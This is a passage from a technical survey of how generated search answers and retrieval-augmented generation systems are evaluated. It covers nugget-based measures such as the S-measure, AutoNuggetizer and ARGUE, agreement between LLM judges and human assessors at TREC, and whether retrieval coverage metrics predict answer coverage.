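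Searchers can work around a lack of diversity in the same way. Someone who types "UPS" and sees only parcel pages can add "university" and search again. A more diverse page would save that person one query, but someone tracking a parcel might have to look past irrelevant results. Sakai and Zeng asked their assessors to think about other people's needs and did not give them a task to complete with either list. To measure the benefit of diversity, an experimenter would have to give people tasks of their own and record how long they took, how many extra queries they needed and whether they succeeded.

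## Scoring one generated answer by the facts it contains

Search engines now often show a generated answer above the links, and a chatbot may show no links at all. Alpha-nDCG and ERR-IA discount documents by rank. A generated answer is a single text with no ranked documents, but each nugget in it has a position. Researchers at NTCIR were scoring texts by nugget position more than ten years before chatbots began to search the web.

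### Nuggets and their positions

NTCIR's 1CLICK task first ran in 2011. For each query, a system returned one short text instead of a list of pages, so the searcher clicked only the search button. Assessors checked the text against a list of nuggets and recorded where each one appeared.

Sakai, Kato and Song designed the S-measure for such texts. Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, describe its user model: people read at a constant speed and have a fixed number of minutes to find what they need. Speed multiplied by time gives a limit, L, in characters. At 500 characters a minute, a typical speed for Korean, two minutes give a limit of 1,000. Each nugget earns the number of characters that remain when the reader reaches the end of it:

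S = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(0, L − positionᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the nugget's weight. The full measure also divides the sum by the score of a very compact text that contains the listed nuggets. The table leaves out this division, sets every weight to 1 and compares two texts that contain the same three nuggets.

| Nuggets end at characters | Credit when L is 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 300 and 900 | 900 + 700 + 100 | 1,700 |
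| 400, 700 and 900 | 600 + 300 + 100 | 1,000 |

Nugget recall is the same for both texts, but the first presents two of the facts much sooner. The S-measure also penalizes repetition, although its formula has no term for it. If the first text used 200 characters to restate its first nugget, the other two would move to positions 500 and 1,100, and the total would fall to 900 + 500 + 0 = 1,400.

Sakai and Dou's U-measure (2013) applies this idea to everything a person reads while searching. The evaluator joins the search results and the pages the person opens into one long text, in reading order, and gives relevant information less credit the later it appears. Suppose someone reads 400 characters of search results and 600 characters of one page, then finds a nugget 300 characters into a second page. The nugget is at position 1,300. If a generated answer has the same nugget 300 characters from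 its start, the position is 300. The evaluator can therefore use the U-measure to compare a generated answer with a list of links, but must know or assume what the person reads.

### A user model for generated answers

In *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*, Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024) proposed a user model for results pages that consist of generated text. They divide an answer into statements, each as short as a phrase or as long as a paragraph. They assume that people read the statements in order, pay less attention as they go on, and stop when they have read enough. These assumptions come from research on how people read documents, because there were no studies of how people read generated answers.

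An answer's score is the sum of its statements' values, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks with position. Sakai and colleagues point out that the S-measure already had such a weight in 2011. It was based on the assumption that people stop reading because they run out of time. Gienapp and colleagues argue that reading a generated answer takes little effort, so people stop because they are satisfied or because the answer is poor. Their view is plausible for a paragraph but less so for a 1,000-word report.

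They think measures like DCG suit this model, but they don't know whether a logarithmic discount matches how readers' attention declines. They also suggest adapting alpha-nDCG to reward answers whose statements cover a range of topics.

Their model needs judgements of the statements, and old judgements are hard to reuse because a generated answer may be new every time. Evaluators usually count unjudged documents as non-relevant, but doing the same with generated text could give even an excellent answer a score of 0. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that evaluators need some way to transfer old judgements to new text. A list of nuggets is one way, because the facts stay the same and a person or a model can look for them in each new answer.

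Sakai and colleagues want to score answers to any query a searcher enters, so they cannot rely on a list prepared in advance. They plan to judge each line of an answer separately and assume that readers are equally likely to stop at any line. The score is the average quality of the lines read, averaged over all the stopping points. If three lines have qualities of 1, 1 and 0, the averages at the three stopping points are 1, 1 and 0.67, which gives a score of 0.89. If the 0 comes first instead, the score is 0.39. But a line that repeats an earlier one earns full credit again because it is still relevant to the query, just as duplicate pages do under precision. To measure coverage, they would pool the sections of several generated answers to the same query and check how much of the pool each answer covers. The pool would not include a subtopic that every system misses.

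### Vital and okay nuggets

TREC's question answering track began using nuggets in 2003 to score answers to definition questions. A nugget was a fact specific enough that an assessor could decide yes or no whether an answer contained it. The assessor listed the nuggets for a question, labelled each one "vital" if a good answer had to include it or "okay" if it was useful but not necessary, and then looked for each nugget in every answer. The score combined recall of the vital nuggets with a penalty for length. An answer could use 100 characters for each nugget it contained, vital or okay, before the penalty began.

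In Nenkova and Passonneau's pyramid method (2004), several people summarize the same documents, and annotators identify the facts in each summary. A fact's weight, which measures its importance, is the number of summaries that contain it, so four summaries give weights from 1 to 4. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts divided by the highest total possible for the same number of facts. If at least two facts have a weight of 4, a summary containing only one of them and a fact of weight 1 scores 5/8. These weights don't depend on one assessor's opinion, but they require several human-written summaries for every topic.

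### How AutoNuggetizer works

The 2024 TREC RAG Track returned to vital and okay nuggets. Its 301 queries came from Bing's search logs and needed more than a short factual answer. One was "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". Systems could use up to 400 words. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe AutoNuggetizer, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to do the assessor's work:

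1. An LLM judge called UMBRELA grades the passages that the search systems found. AutoNuggetizer keeps those that are at least related to the query.
2. GPT-4o reads up to ten passages at a time, together with the current list of nuggets, and updates the list. Each nugget has at most 12 words. The list has at most 30 nuggets, with the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20.
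4. GPT-4o compares each answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all.

The track's main score is strict vital recall:

V_strict = vital nuggets the answer fully supports ÷ vital nuggets on the list

Partial support gets no credit. A system's score is the average over all queries. Other versions give half credit for partial support, or include the "okay" nuggets with full or half weight.

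Pradeep and colleagues show one answer to the question about African rulers, judged by both GPT-4o and an assessor. The automatic list has nine vital nuggets, and the assessor's has six. The assessor made that list by editing a different draft, which GPT-4o had written from passages that people judged relevant. The table compares three facts that appear on both lists in nearly the same words.

| Fact about African rulers | Automatic list and judgement | Assessor's list and judgement |
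|---|---|---|
| Sold slaves to Europeans | Vital, full support | Vital, full support |
| Transported captives to coastal forts | Vital, full support | Vital, no support |
| Received firearms in exchange | Vital, partial support | Okay, full support |
| Strict vital recall, all vital nuggets | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The answer says that rulers took captives to the coast but doesn't mention forts. It includes guns among the goods the rulers received. Both judges' decisions about the forts are defensible, but GPT-4o was too strict about the guns. Much of the difference in the scores comes from which facts are marked vital in each list.

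The automatic draft that the assessor edited also contained repetitive nuggets, although the instructions tell GPT-4o to avoid redundancy. Three separate vital nuggets stated that the rulers' involvement was crucial for the slave trade, that their cooperation enabled it on a large scale, and that their complicity was essential for its scale. One sentence could get credit for all three. The assessor kept only the nugget about cooperation, and split a vital nugget about selling war captives, criminals and debtors into three okay ones. As with TREC's subtopics for web search, these choices change the score of the same answer.

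### Agreement with human assessors

The first results covered 21 topics and 45 submissions. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56 topics. For 36 topics, assessors edited automatically generated nuggets, which took about an hour per topic. For the other 20, they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours per topic. In both cases, the same assessor then matched the nuggets to the answers without seeing the model's decisions.

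On the 36 topics with edited nuggets, Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of the submissions was 0.887, which means that about 94% of pairs of submissions were in the same order if there were no ties. On the 20 topics with nuggets written by people, tau was 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. The smaller number of topics explains part of this drop, since tau was 0.826 on a subset of 20 topics with edited nuggets. The rest may arise because assessors who edit a model's draft tend to keep some of its choices, which makes the edited lists more similar to the automatic ones. The tau of 0.727 is therefore the better estimate of how well AutoNuggetizer reproduces what people would have done without it.

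Agreement was much weaker on individual topics. With edited nuggets, tau calculated separately for each topic averaged 0.490, which corresponds to agreement on about 75% of pairs. Errors on single topics partly cancel out in an average over many, so AutoNuggetizer can identify the better of two systems more reliably than the better of two answers. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the tool is not adequate for finding faults in individual answers.

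When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to the answers, the average tau per topic rose to 0.662. This division of work is sensible because people edit the nuggets once per topic, while the matching has to be repeated for every answer. The higher tau also suggests that deciding which facts matter causes more disagreement than finding them in an answer.

GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, it found full support in 27.2% of cases and partial support in 18.7%, while the assessors found full support in 35.6% and partial support in 6.6%. Only one assessor made each set of judgements, so the results don't show how often two people would have disagreed.

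LLM judges are sometimes more lenient than people. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 20 submissions that both human assessors and GPT-4.1 matched to the same kind of edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 gave every submission a higher strict vital recall than the assessors did. The submission that the assessors scored highest received 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if the judges rank the systems similarly.

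### Nuggets that need a citation

Under strict vital recall, an answer earns full credit for a vital nugget even if it cites an irrelevant page or no page at all. The RAG Track checks citations separately, by judging whether the cited passage supports each sentence.

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed ARGUE, a framework that combines the two checks. Each nugget is a question with one or more accepted answers. For the cruise company in the 2008 alpha-nDCG experiment, a nugget could be the question "Which cruise line tried to take over the company in 1999?" with that cruise line's name as the answer. A report that mentions a takeover attempt without naming the cruise line doesn't answer the question. The report must also cite a document that supports the name.

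According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), ARGUE doesn't require another citation for a sentence that repeats earlier information in the report. A report can also get credit for correctly stating that the documents do not answer a question. Ordinary nugget recall would give no credit for such a statement.

TREC's RAGTIME track used ARGUE in 2025 to evaluate reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request described the problem and the person who wanted the report (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*). One described an archaeologist who wanted theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. Assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request. They then checked every sentence in the reports for answers to these questions and for support from its citations. If a sentence cited several documents, each one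 had to support the whole sentence.

The best system covered only about 23% of the nuggets in the short reports, which had a limit of 2,000 characters. An evaluation error may have lowered this score. The work was distributed incorrectly, so assessors never judged 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence-citation pairs, and GPT-5 Mini judged them instead. The resulting coverage scores were almost identical to what they would have been if every missing pair had counted as unsupported.

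Lawrie and colleagues also scored the short reports with Auto-ARGUE, Walden and colleagues' program for applying the framework with an LLM judge. Auto-ARGUE used the nuggets that people had written, but its scores were much higher than those from the mostly human evaluation. For one baseline system, nugget coverage was 49.8% with Auto-ARGUE and 22.7% with the mostly human evaluation. Kendall's tau between the two rankings on nugget coverage was 0.549, so about 23% of pairs of systems swapped order, if there were no ties. This agreement is considerably worse than AutoNuggetizer's in 2024, even though AutoNuggetizer also had to generate the nuggets. But the two figures come from different systems and judges, and ARGUE requires a correct decision about the citation as well as the fact.

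Auto-ARGUE still needs people to write its questions and answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) presents a way to generate them automatically. For 2026, the RAGTIME organisers planned a task in which systems write the questions a report should answer. Each system's score would depend on how many of the assessors' nuggets its questions match.

### Longer questions and longer answers

In 2025, the RAG Track replaced short queries with paragraphs called narratives. One is about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about changes in equipment and training. GPT-4.1 divided each narrative into sub-narratives, and people checked and edited them. The sub-narratives act as subtopics, and each nugget belongs to one. Upadhyay and colleagues count a sub-narrative as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. The table shows five nuggets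 from the sports narrative and how well one answer supports them.

| Sub-narrative | Nugget | Importance | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes' pay | Pay is highly unequal and controversial | Vital | Full |
| Culture | International events foster national pride | Vital | Partial |
| Business | Business interests shape pay, media rights and management | Vital | Partial |
| Business | Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Okay | None |
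| Society | Sport fosters social cohesion | Okay | Full |

On these five nuggets, strict vital recall is 1/3, because the answer fully supports only one of the three vital nuggets, the one on pay. Sub-narrative coverage is 2/4, because it also counts the okay nugget on social cohesion. Sub-narrative coverage is subtopic recall applied to one text, and it has the same weakness as subtopic recall for documents, since one fact about athletes' pay scores as much as a thorough discussion.

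Coverage is therefore much easier to achieve than strict vital recall. The best submission in the fully human evaluation addressed most parts of the question (coverage of 0.70) but left out most of the facts the assessors considered essential (strict vital recall of 0.39).

The 2026 track raised the limit to 1,024 words and used several lists of facts. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the team's seven submissions, including brief-hybrid, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, and owa-glm5, which used the open-weight model GLM-5. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a system from another team. The table shows strict vital recall under each list.

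| List of facts | Narratives | Track median | brief-hybrid | owa-glm5 | DM-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics written by people | 17 | 0.716 | 0.892 | 0.853 | 0.536 |
| Nuggets written by people | 25 | 0.488 | 0.691 | 0.550 | 0.461 |
| Automatic nuggets | 25 | 0.155 | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.077 |

The last two rows use the same narratives and the same answers. Irankhah and colleagues describe the higher of their two nugget scores as human assessment, but according to Zendel and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the nuggets to the answers for all three lists. If so, the difference comes entirely from who wrote the nuggets. With the automatic list, the median falls by more than two thirds, while brief-hybrid loses only 0.047. The choice of list changes the gaps between systems as well as their overall scores.

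Longer answers tended to score higher. The average within-topic rank correlation between length and coverage was 0.42 for the rubrics and 0.72 for the automatic nuggets. But length can't explain the whole difference between the lists, because DM-Lab's answers averaged 996 words, more than brief-hybrid's 834, but scored only 0.077 on the automatic nuggets.

### Repetition, errors and readability

Repetition doesn't affect plain nugget recall, because each nugget is counted only as present or absent. The answer about African rulers states several times that they captured and supplied slaves to European traders, and its last two sentences summarize earlier points. Deleting those two sentences would probably leave its score unchanged. Alpha-nDCG, applied to the sentences in order, would give some credit for each repetition.

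Under a word limit, repetition lowers an answer's recall only if it takes up space the answer would otherwise have used for new facts. Suppose an answer covers six of ten vital nuggets in 200 words and then repeats them in another 200. Its recall is 0.6 with or without the repetition. With a 400-word limit, the repetition takes up the space in which the answer could have covered the other four nuggets, but with a 1,024-word limit, 624 words remain for them.

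Cutting an answer off at the length limit can also penalize repetition, depending on where it occurs. At RAGTIME, most reports were too long, and the organisers scored only the part within the limit. If the limit in the example were 200 words, the cut would remove only the second copy of each fact, and recall would stay at 0.6. If the answer instead stated each fact twice before the next, the cut would remove about half of the facts, and recall would fall to 0.3. The S-measure penalizes the second arrangement even without a cut, because each repetition delays the facts that follow. TREC's 2003 length allowance would penalize either arrangement if the answer exceeded it.

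Plain recall also doesn't penalize errors. An answer that includes every vital nugget and adds three false statements still scores 1. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes lists of facts an answer must or should include, plus "avoid" nuggets for information that is wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable. A weighted score can then deduct credit for "avoid" nuggets, but only for mistakes someone has listed. ARGUE's citation check can catch unexpected mistakes, unless the cited document makes the same mistake.

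Writing for nugget recall can also make an answer unpleasant to read. The DM-Lab system extracted claims from its sources, turned each into a sentence and merged the sentences in the order it selected them. Irankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce a list of facts with weak transitions. Human assessors compared pairs of answers, and the organisers used the assessors' choices to calculate a rating for each system. On the 17 narratives with rubrics, DM-Lab's rating was 975 and owa-glm5's was 1,213.

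On those narratives, people also preferred owa-glm5 to sol-research-first, another of Zendel and colleagues' systems, on 13 of 17 topics, although owa-glm5 had lower strict vital recall (0.853 compared with 0.892). On a question about school safety, owa-glm5 covered 25% of the vital items and won 13 of its 14 comparisons, while sol-research-first covered 75% and won six of 14. Answers from owa-glm5 were shorter and easier to read, but the size of the readability gap on a topic did not predict how strongly people preferred them.

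The preference reversed on the other 25 narratives, where assessors wrote nuggets before comparing the answers. The reversal was not statistically significant, and the topics were different. Still, writing a list of facts may lead people to look for those facts when they compare answers. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) instead extract nuggets from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, so that the list reflects the preferences.

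## Retrieved coverage and answer coverage

Scoring the documents a model reads takes less work than scoring its answers, because researchers can reuse judgements of documents. If alpha-nDCG or subtopic recall reliably predicted how complete the answers would be, researchers could compare search systems without generating any answers.

### Sub-questions from a summary

*Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (Ju, Verberne and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRUX, a test that scores documents this way. It uses two collections of news articles, DUC and Multi-News, with human-written summaries of small groups of articles. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B used each summary to write a report request and 10 or 15 sub-questions. The model also split the articles into short passages and rated from 0 to 5 how well each passage answered each sub-question. A rating of 3 or more counts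 as an answer, and CRUX drops any sub-question that no passage answers. The remaining sub-questions serve as subtopics, so the measure the paper calls coverage is subtopic recall.

One summary describes a high school graduation at which the valedictorian ended a speech by dancing to a Taylor Swift song. Eight sub-questions remain, and three passages together answer all of them. The first passage answers three, including which song. The second answers three more, including the theme of the speech. The third repeats the theme and answers the last two, which are where the student will go to college and what they will study. A system that finds only the first two passages has a coverage of 6/8.

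Ju and colleagues gave various sets of passages to a smaller Llama model, which wrote the reports, and scored the reports on the same sub-questions. The oracle set comes from a greedy selection that already knows which passages answer which sub-questions. These are the results for DUC:

| Passages given to the model | Coverage of the passages | Coverage of the report |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.7% |
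| BM25 | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| Search system with the highest coverage | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| Oracle | 100% | 64.6% |

Passages with higher coverage led to reports with higher coverage, but with diminishing returns. Replacing BM25 with the best search system added 12 points to passage coverage and 9 to report coverage. The oracle added another 43 points to passage coverage but only 20 to report coverage. On Multi-News, the oracle's reports had 61.8% coverage.

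The length limit doesn't explain the loss, because the model could write a report as long as the oracle passages. The LLM judge may have missed some answers, but it found 95.3% coverage in the human-written summaries, so it can usually find answers in dense text. The model also answered about a quarter of the sub-questions without any passages, so some of the 64.6% may come from its training.

Ju and colleagues then tested which passage score best predicted report coverage. On 48 sets of ten passages from DUC, Kendall's tau with report coverage was 0.68 for passage coverage, 0.67 for alpha-nDCG and 0.56 for ordinary nDCG. With 20 passages as input, alpha-nDCG's advantage over ordinary nDCG disappeared, and both had a tau of 0.70 on DUC and 0.58 on Multi-News.

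### Linking documents to nuggets

CRUX needs a human-written summary for every topic. Samuel and colleagues instead built CoverageBench by adapting existing collections. It has 334 topics in seven collections, including the two from CRUX.

| Collection | Topics | Nuggets | Source of the links to documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR 2024 | 19 | Questions and answers written by assessors | Assessors |
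| RAG 2024 | 56 | Facts written or edited by assessors | Llama 3.3 70B |
| RAGTIME 2025 | 34 | Questions and answers written by assessors | Llama 3.3 70B |
| CAsT 2020 | 25 | Questions from one conversation | Assessors and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Fair Ranking 2022 | 50 | Demographic attributes | Existing labels on the documents |
| CRUX, DUC | 50 | Sub-questions from a summary | Llama 3.1 70B |
| CRUX, Multi-News | 100 | Sub-questions from a summary | Llama 3.1 70B |

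The Fair Ranking track tested whether search results gave fair exposure to different groups, so its nuggets are names of groups rather than facts. For its topic on architecture, the nuggets include "South America", "South-eastern Asia" and levels of popularity such as "Medium-Low". A relevant page covers "South America" if its label places its subject there, regardless of the page's content. A high alpha-nDCG on this collection shows that the pages come from many groups, which is useful to know but has little to do with how many facts an answer could take from them. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) left the collection out of their experiments in *Decompose, Estimate, Select* because of its nuggets.

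A document earns credit only for the nuggets linked to it, so the links matter as much as the nuggets. TREC never fully recorded these links for RAG 2024, so Samuel and colleagues used Llama to identify which nuggets each document contained. They then compared the results with the assessors' relevance judgements, counting a document as relevant if Llama found at least one nugget in it. Precision was 69% and recall was 90%.

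These figures don't measure whether each link is correct. Suppose a page says only that African rulers sold captives to Europeans, and Llama also links it to the nugget about coastal forts. The comparison counts the page as correct if an assessor called it relevant, even though one of its two links is wrong. A precision of 69% means that assessors had not marked as relevant 31% of the documents in which Llama found a nugget. Either Llama found nuggets that weren't there, or the assessors rejected documents that contained useful facts. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same links, attributes the low precision to the fact that assessors could call a document relevant without finding a specific nugget in it, but such documents would lower recall, not precision.

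The check on RAGTIME was more direct. Samuel and colleagues inferred some links between documents and nuggets from the assessors' work on submitted reports. If a sentence contained a nugget and the cited document supported the sentence, that document should contain the nugget too. Llama found 72% of these links. The researchers inspected 60 of the links it missed, and only 17 were genuine. If that sample is typical and the links Llama found are correct, its recall was about 90%. The researchers did not check how many of Llama's 38,108 positive judgements were wrong.

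CRUX has the opposite problem, because its judge, Llama, is too strict. Ju and colleagues found that Llama recognised only 40% of the passage and sub-question pairs that human raters considered answered. In the graduation example, Llama found answers to four of the eight sub-questions in the human-written summary. Ju and colleagues read the summary themselves and found three more, so its coverage should have been 7/8 instead of 4/8.

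### Fifteen search set-ups and four pipelines

Samuel and colleagues used NeuCLIR and RAG 2024 for the largest test of whether retrieved coverage predicts answer coverage. They built 15 search set-ups from five search methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers, which are models that reorder the top 100 results. They connected each set-up to four pipelines for writing answers:

- GPT-Researcher with one query reads the top 50 documents for the original question.
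- GPT-Researcher with three queries adds two queries that the model writes.
- Bullet List has the model write ten queries, takes the top five documents for each and extracts the important facts.
- A pipeline built with LangGraph searches, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again.

A Llama 70B model wrote all the answers, and Auto-ARGUE scored them, counting a nugget only if its citation supported it. The table shows the correlation (Pearson's r) between each score of the top 20 documents and the nugget coverage of the answers. An r of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and an r of 1 means all the points lie on a rising line. The last two columns use each set-up's average over all topics.

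| Pipeline | Per topic: alpha-nDCG | Per topic: relevance nDCG | Per set-up: alpha-nDCG | Per set-up: relevance nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuCLIR, GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| NeuCLIR, GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| NeuCLIR, Bullet List | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| NeuCLIR, LangGraph | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| RAG 2024, GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
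| RAG 2024, GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| RAG 2024, Bullet List | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Per topic, alpha-nDCG did better than relevance nDCG for every pipeline. On NeuCLIR, whose topics are detailed requests for reports, relevance nDCG was close to zero for three of the four pipelines. The gap was much smaller on RAG 2024, whose questions are shorter. Samuel and colleagues suggest that one very relevant document can often answer these shorter questions.

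These correlations are moderate at best. A straight line explains between 7% and 31% of the variation (r²). Most of alpha-nDCG's advantage on NeuCLIR comes from its labels rather than its penalty for repetition. For GPT-Researcher with one query, switching nDCG from relevance labels to nugget labels raised its correlation from 0.14 to 0.43, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.56. For Bullet List, adding the penalty barely raised the correlation.

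The per-topic correlations are hard to interpret because they pool all the topics. If many articles mention every nugget for an easy topic, all 15 set-ups will find the nuggets and all the answers will probably include them. A mixture of easy and hard topics would therefore create a correlation even if changing the search set-up never changed an answer. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports a correlation of almost 0.7 between the recall of claims in retrieved text and people's ratings of the answers, but calls document relevance alone an implausible explanation.

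Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026), in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, compared retrieval quality with answer quality within each topic. They had GPT-4o write 30 versions of each of the 56 RAG 2024 queries, generated an answer from the top five documents for each version, and scored the answers with nuggets. The version with the highest nDCG often did not produce the best answer. They scored the documents only for relevance, so we don't know whether alpha-nDCG would have picked better versions.

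### Choosing a search system

Someone building a RAG system usually wants to know which search set-up is better on average, and alpha-nDCG's advantage mostly disappears in that comparison. Samuel and colleagues state that coverage metrics are "consistently more predictive" than relevance metrics, but their per-set-up results don't support this for alpha-nDCG. Relevance nDCG was slightly more predictive for two of the four NeuCLIR pipelines and for all three on RAG 2024. The claim is more defensible for other coverage metrics. For both GPT-Researcher pipelines on NeuCLIR, subtopic recall and relevance nDCG were within 0.1 of each other, and nDCG with nugget labels beat both or tied with the better one.

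These comparisons are also very uncertain because they include only 15 set-ups. The 95% interval for the Bullet List correlation of 0.46 runs from about −0.07 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with no relationship. For GPT-Researcher with one query, the intervals are 0.51 to 0.93 for alpha-nDCG and 0.60 to 0.95 for relevance nDCG. The calculation treats the set-ups as independent, but many share a search method or a reranker, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

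Much of the strongest NeuCLIR result also depends on the three weakest of the 15 set-ups, which have the lowest published scores on both alpha-nDCG and relevance nDCG. Without them, the correlation for GPT-Researcher with one query falls from 0.81 to 0.09 for alpha-nDCG and from 0.85 to 0.44 for relevance nDCG. Researchers can use either metric to identify a poor search system, but there is little evidence that they can use either to rank the good ones.

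One outlier makes the correlations much lower for GPT-Researcher with three queries on RAG 2024. BM25 with one of the rerankers led to a nugget coverage of 0.263, while the other 14 set-ups scored between 0.512 and 0.620. Samuel and colleagues cite this score as an example of how noisy full evaluations are, though it may be a failed run. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.40 to 0.70 for alpha-nDCG and from 0.51 to 0.78 for relevance nDCG.

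Another result suggests that these correlations reflect the general quality of a search system more than its coverage of particular topics. For GPT-Researcher with one query, relevance nDCG on RAG 2024 predicted NeuCLIR answers better than any score measured on NeuCLIR itself, with a correlation of 0.90, even though RAG 2024 uses different questions and documents.

The correlations are weaker for the more complex pipelines because the metrics score the documents retrieved for the original question, and only GPT-Researcher with one query relies entirely on that list. Bullet List runs ten queries of its own. On NeuCLIR, its answers covered 57.0% of the nuggets with plain BM25 and 59.9% with the best set-up, although alpha-nDCG rose from 0.349 to 0.720. To evaluate search for such a pipeline, a researcher would have to score the documents it collected.

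Samuel and colleagues also tested articles generated from videos, using ten search set-ups. The correlation between alpha-nDCG and answer coverage was −0.58, with a 95% interval of about −0.89 to 0.08. They attribute this to the model's prior knowledge, since the videos show major events that it had almost certainly seen in training. They still conclude that their findings hold for video because better search went with more accurate articles, although the question was about coverage rather than accuracy.

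### Training a search system for coverage

If the coverage of retrieved documents matters, a search system could optimise for it directly. Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Coverage*, trained a system called CoveR on about 80,000 research questions from Bing's logs. GPT-4 had split each question into sub-questions, and Llama judged which documents answered them. CoveR was trained to give higher scores to documents that answer at least half of the sub-questions than to documents that answer none.

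CoveR raised alpha-nDCG@10 on NeuCLIR from 0.458 to 0.577 compared with the same model trained on ordinary relevance data. The gains on the two CRUX collections were 0.057 and 0.089. Precision rose on all three collections, so part of the gain comes from finding more relevant documents. CoveR scores each document separately, so it has no way to avoid repetition, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. They did not generate answers, so the gains are for retrieval only.

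Rerankers can take sub-questions into account without special training. *LANCER* (Ju, Landry and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write sub-questions, rate how well each document answers them and reorder the documents by those ratings. On NeuCLIR, with BM25 as the first step, this raised alpha-nDCG@10 from 0.530 to 0.655. Using the assessors' questions instead of the model's raised it to 0.767. The model wrote only two sub-questions by default, while the assessors' lists had about 22 nuggets, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wording of the questions matters.

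Tu and colleagues combined coverage training with explicit selection. They took BM25's top 100 documents for each RAG 2024 topic and ranked them with a model trained for coverage as CoveR was. GPT-4o wrote ten sub-questions per topic, and another model estimated which documents answered each one. A greedy algorithm then used these estimates to choose ten documents. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, but only as measured by the estimates, which may be wrong. In place of the estimates, the oracle used the LLM-made links that also determine the scores.

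| Method | Alpha-nDCG@10 | Subtopic recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on relevance | 0.625 | 0.744 |
| With coverage training | 0.656 | 0.762 |
| With sub-questions and greedy selection | 0.702 | 0.770 |
| With the real nuggets as sub-questions | 0.718 | 0.781 |
| Oracle | 0.887 | 0.858 |

The full method improved alpha-nDCG by 0.077 but subtopic recall by only 0.026. The ten documents therefore contained few additional nuggets, and most of the alpha-nDCG gain must come from a better order or from more copies of nuggets already present. Order and repetition matter less to a model that reads all ten documents than to a person who may stop after three.

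Tu and colleagues acknowledge that 0.702 is optimistic, because they chose a setting of the selection step using the same topics they scored it on. With the two other settings they tried, the method scored 0.677 and 0.672. They did not test the differences in the table for statistical significance.

### More facts in the documents, no more in the answer

Tu and colleagues then generated answers from three sets of ten documents: the ranking with coverage training, their full method and the oracle. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote answers of about 12 sentences, and Llama 3.3 70B judged the nuggets. The table covers only the 54 topics whose documents contained at least one nugget, so subtopic recall is slightly higher than before.

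| | Coverage-trained ranking | Full method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuggets in the documents | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.888 |
| Share of those nuggets that reached the answer | 0.294 | 0.326 | 0.275 |
| Nuggets in the answer | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.247 |
| Vital nuggets with full support | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.322 |
| Sentences supported by their citations | 0.715 | 0.711 | 0.642 |

The oracle's documents contained clearly more nuggets than the full method's, but its answers did not. For a topic with 14 nuggets, about the average, the oracle's documents would contain 12 and the full method's 11, while the answer from either would contain three or four.

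None of the differences between the full method's answers and the oracle's is significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't show that the oracle's answers were worse. They do suggest that its extra evidence had little effect. If the oracle's answers had included the same share of retrieved nuggets as the full method's, the extra evidence would have raised their coverage by about 0.03. The reported p-value of 0.32 implies that the oracle is unlikely to have had an advantage of more than about 0.02.

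The full method's small lead over the coverage-trained ranking isn't reliable either. On DUC, the full method's documents covered slightly more sub-questions than the ranking's, but its answer coverage was 0.024 lower. Over both collections, answer coverage differed by only 0.003. Tu and colleagues therefore don't claim that selecting for coverage consistently improves answers.

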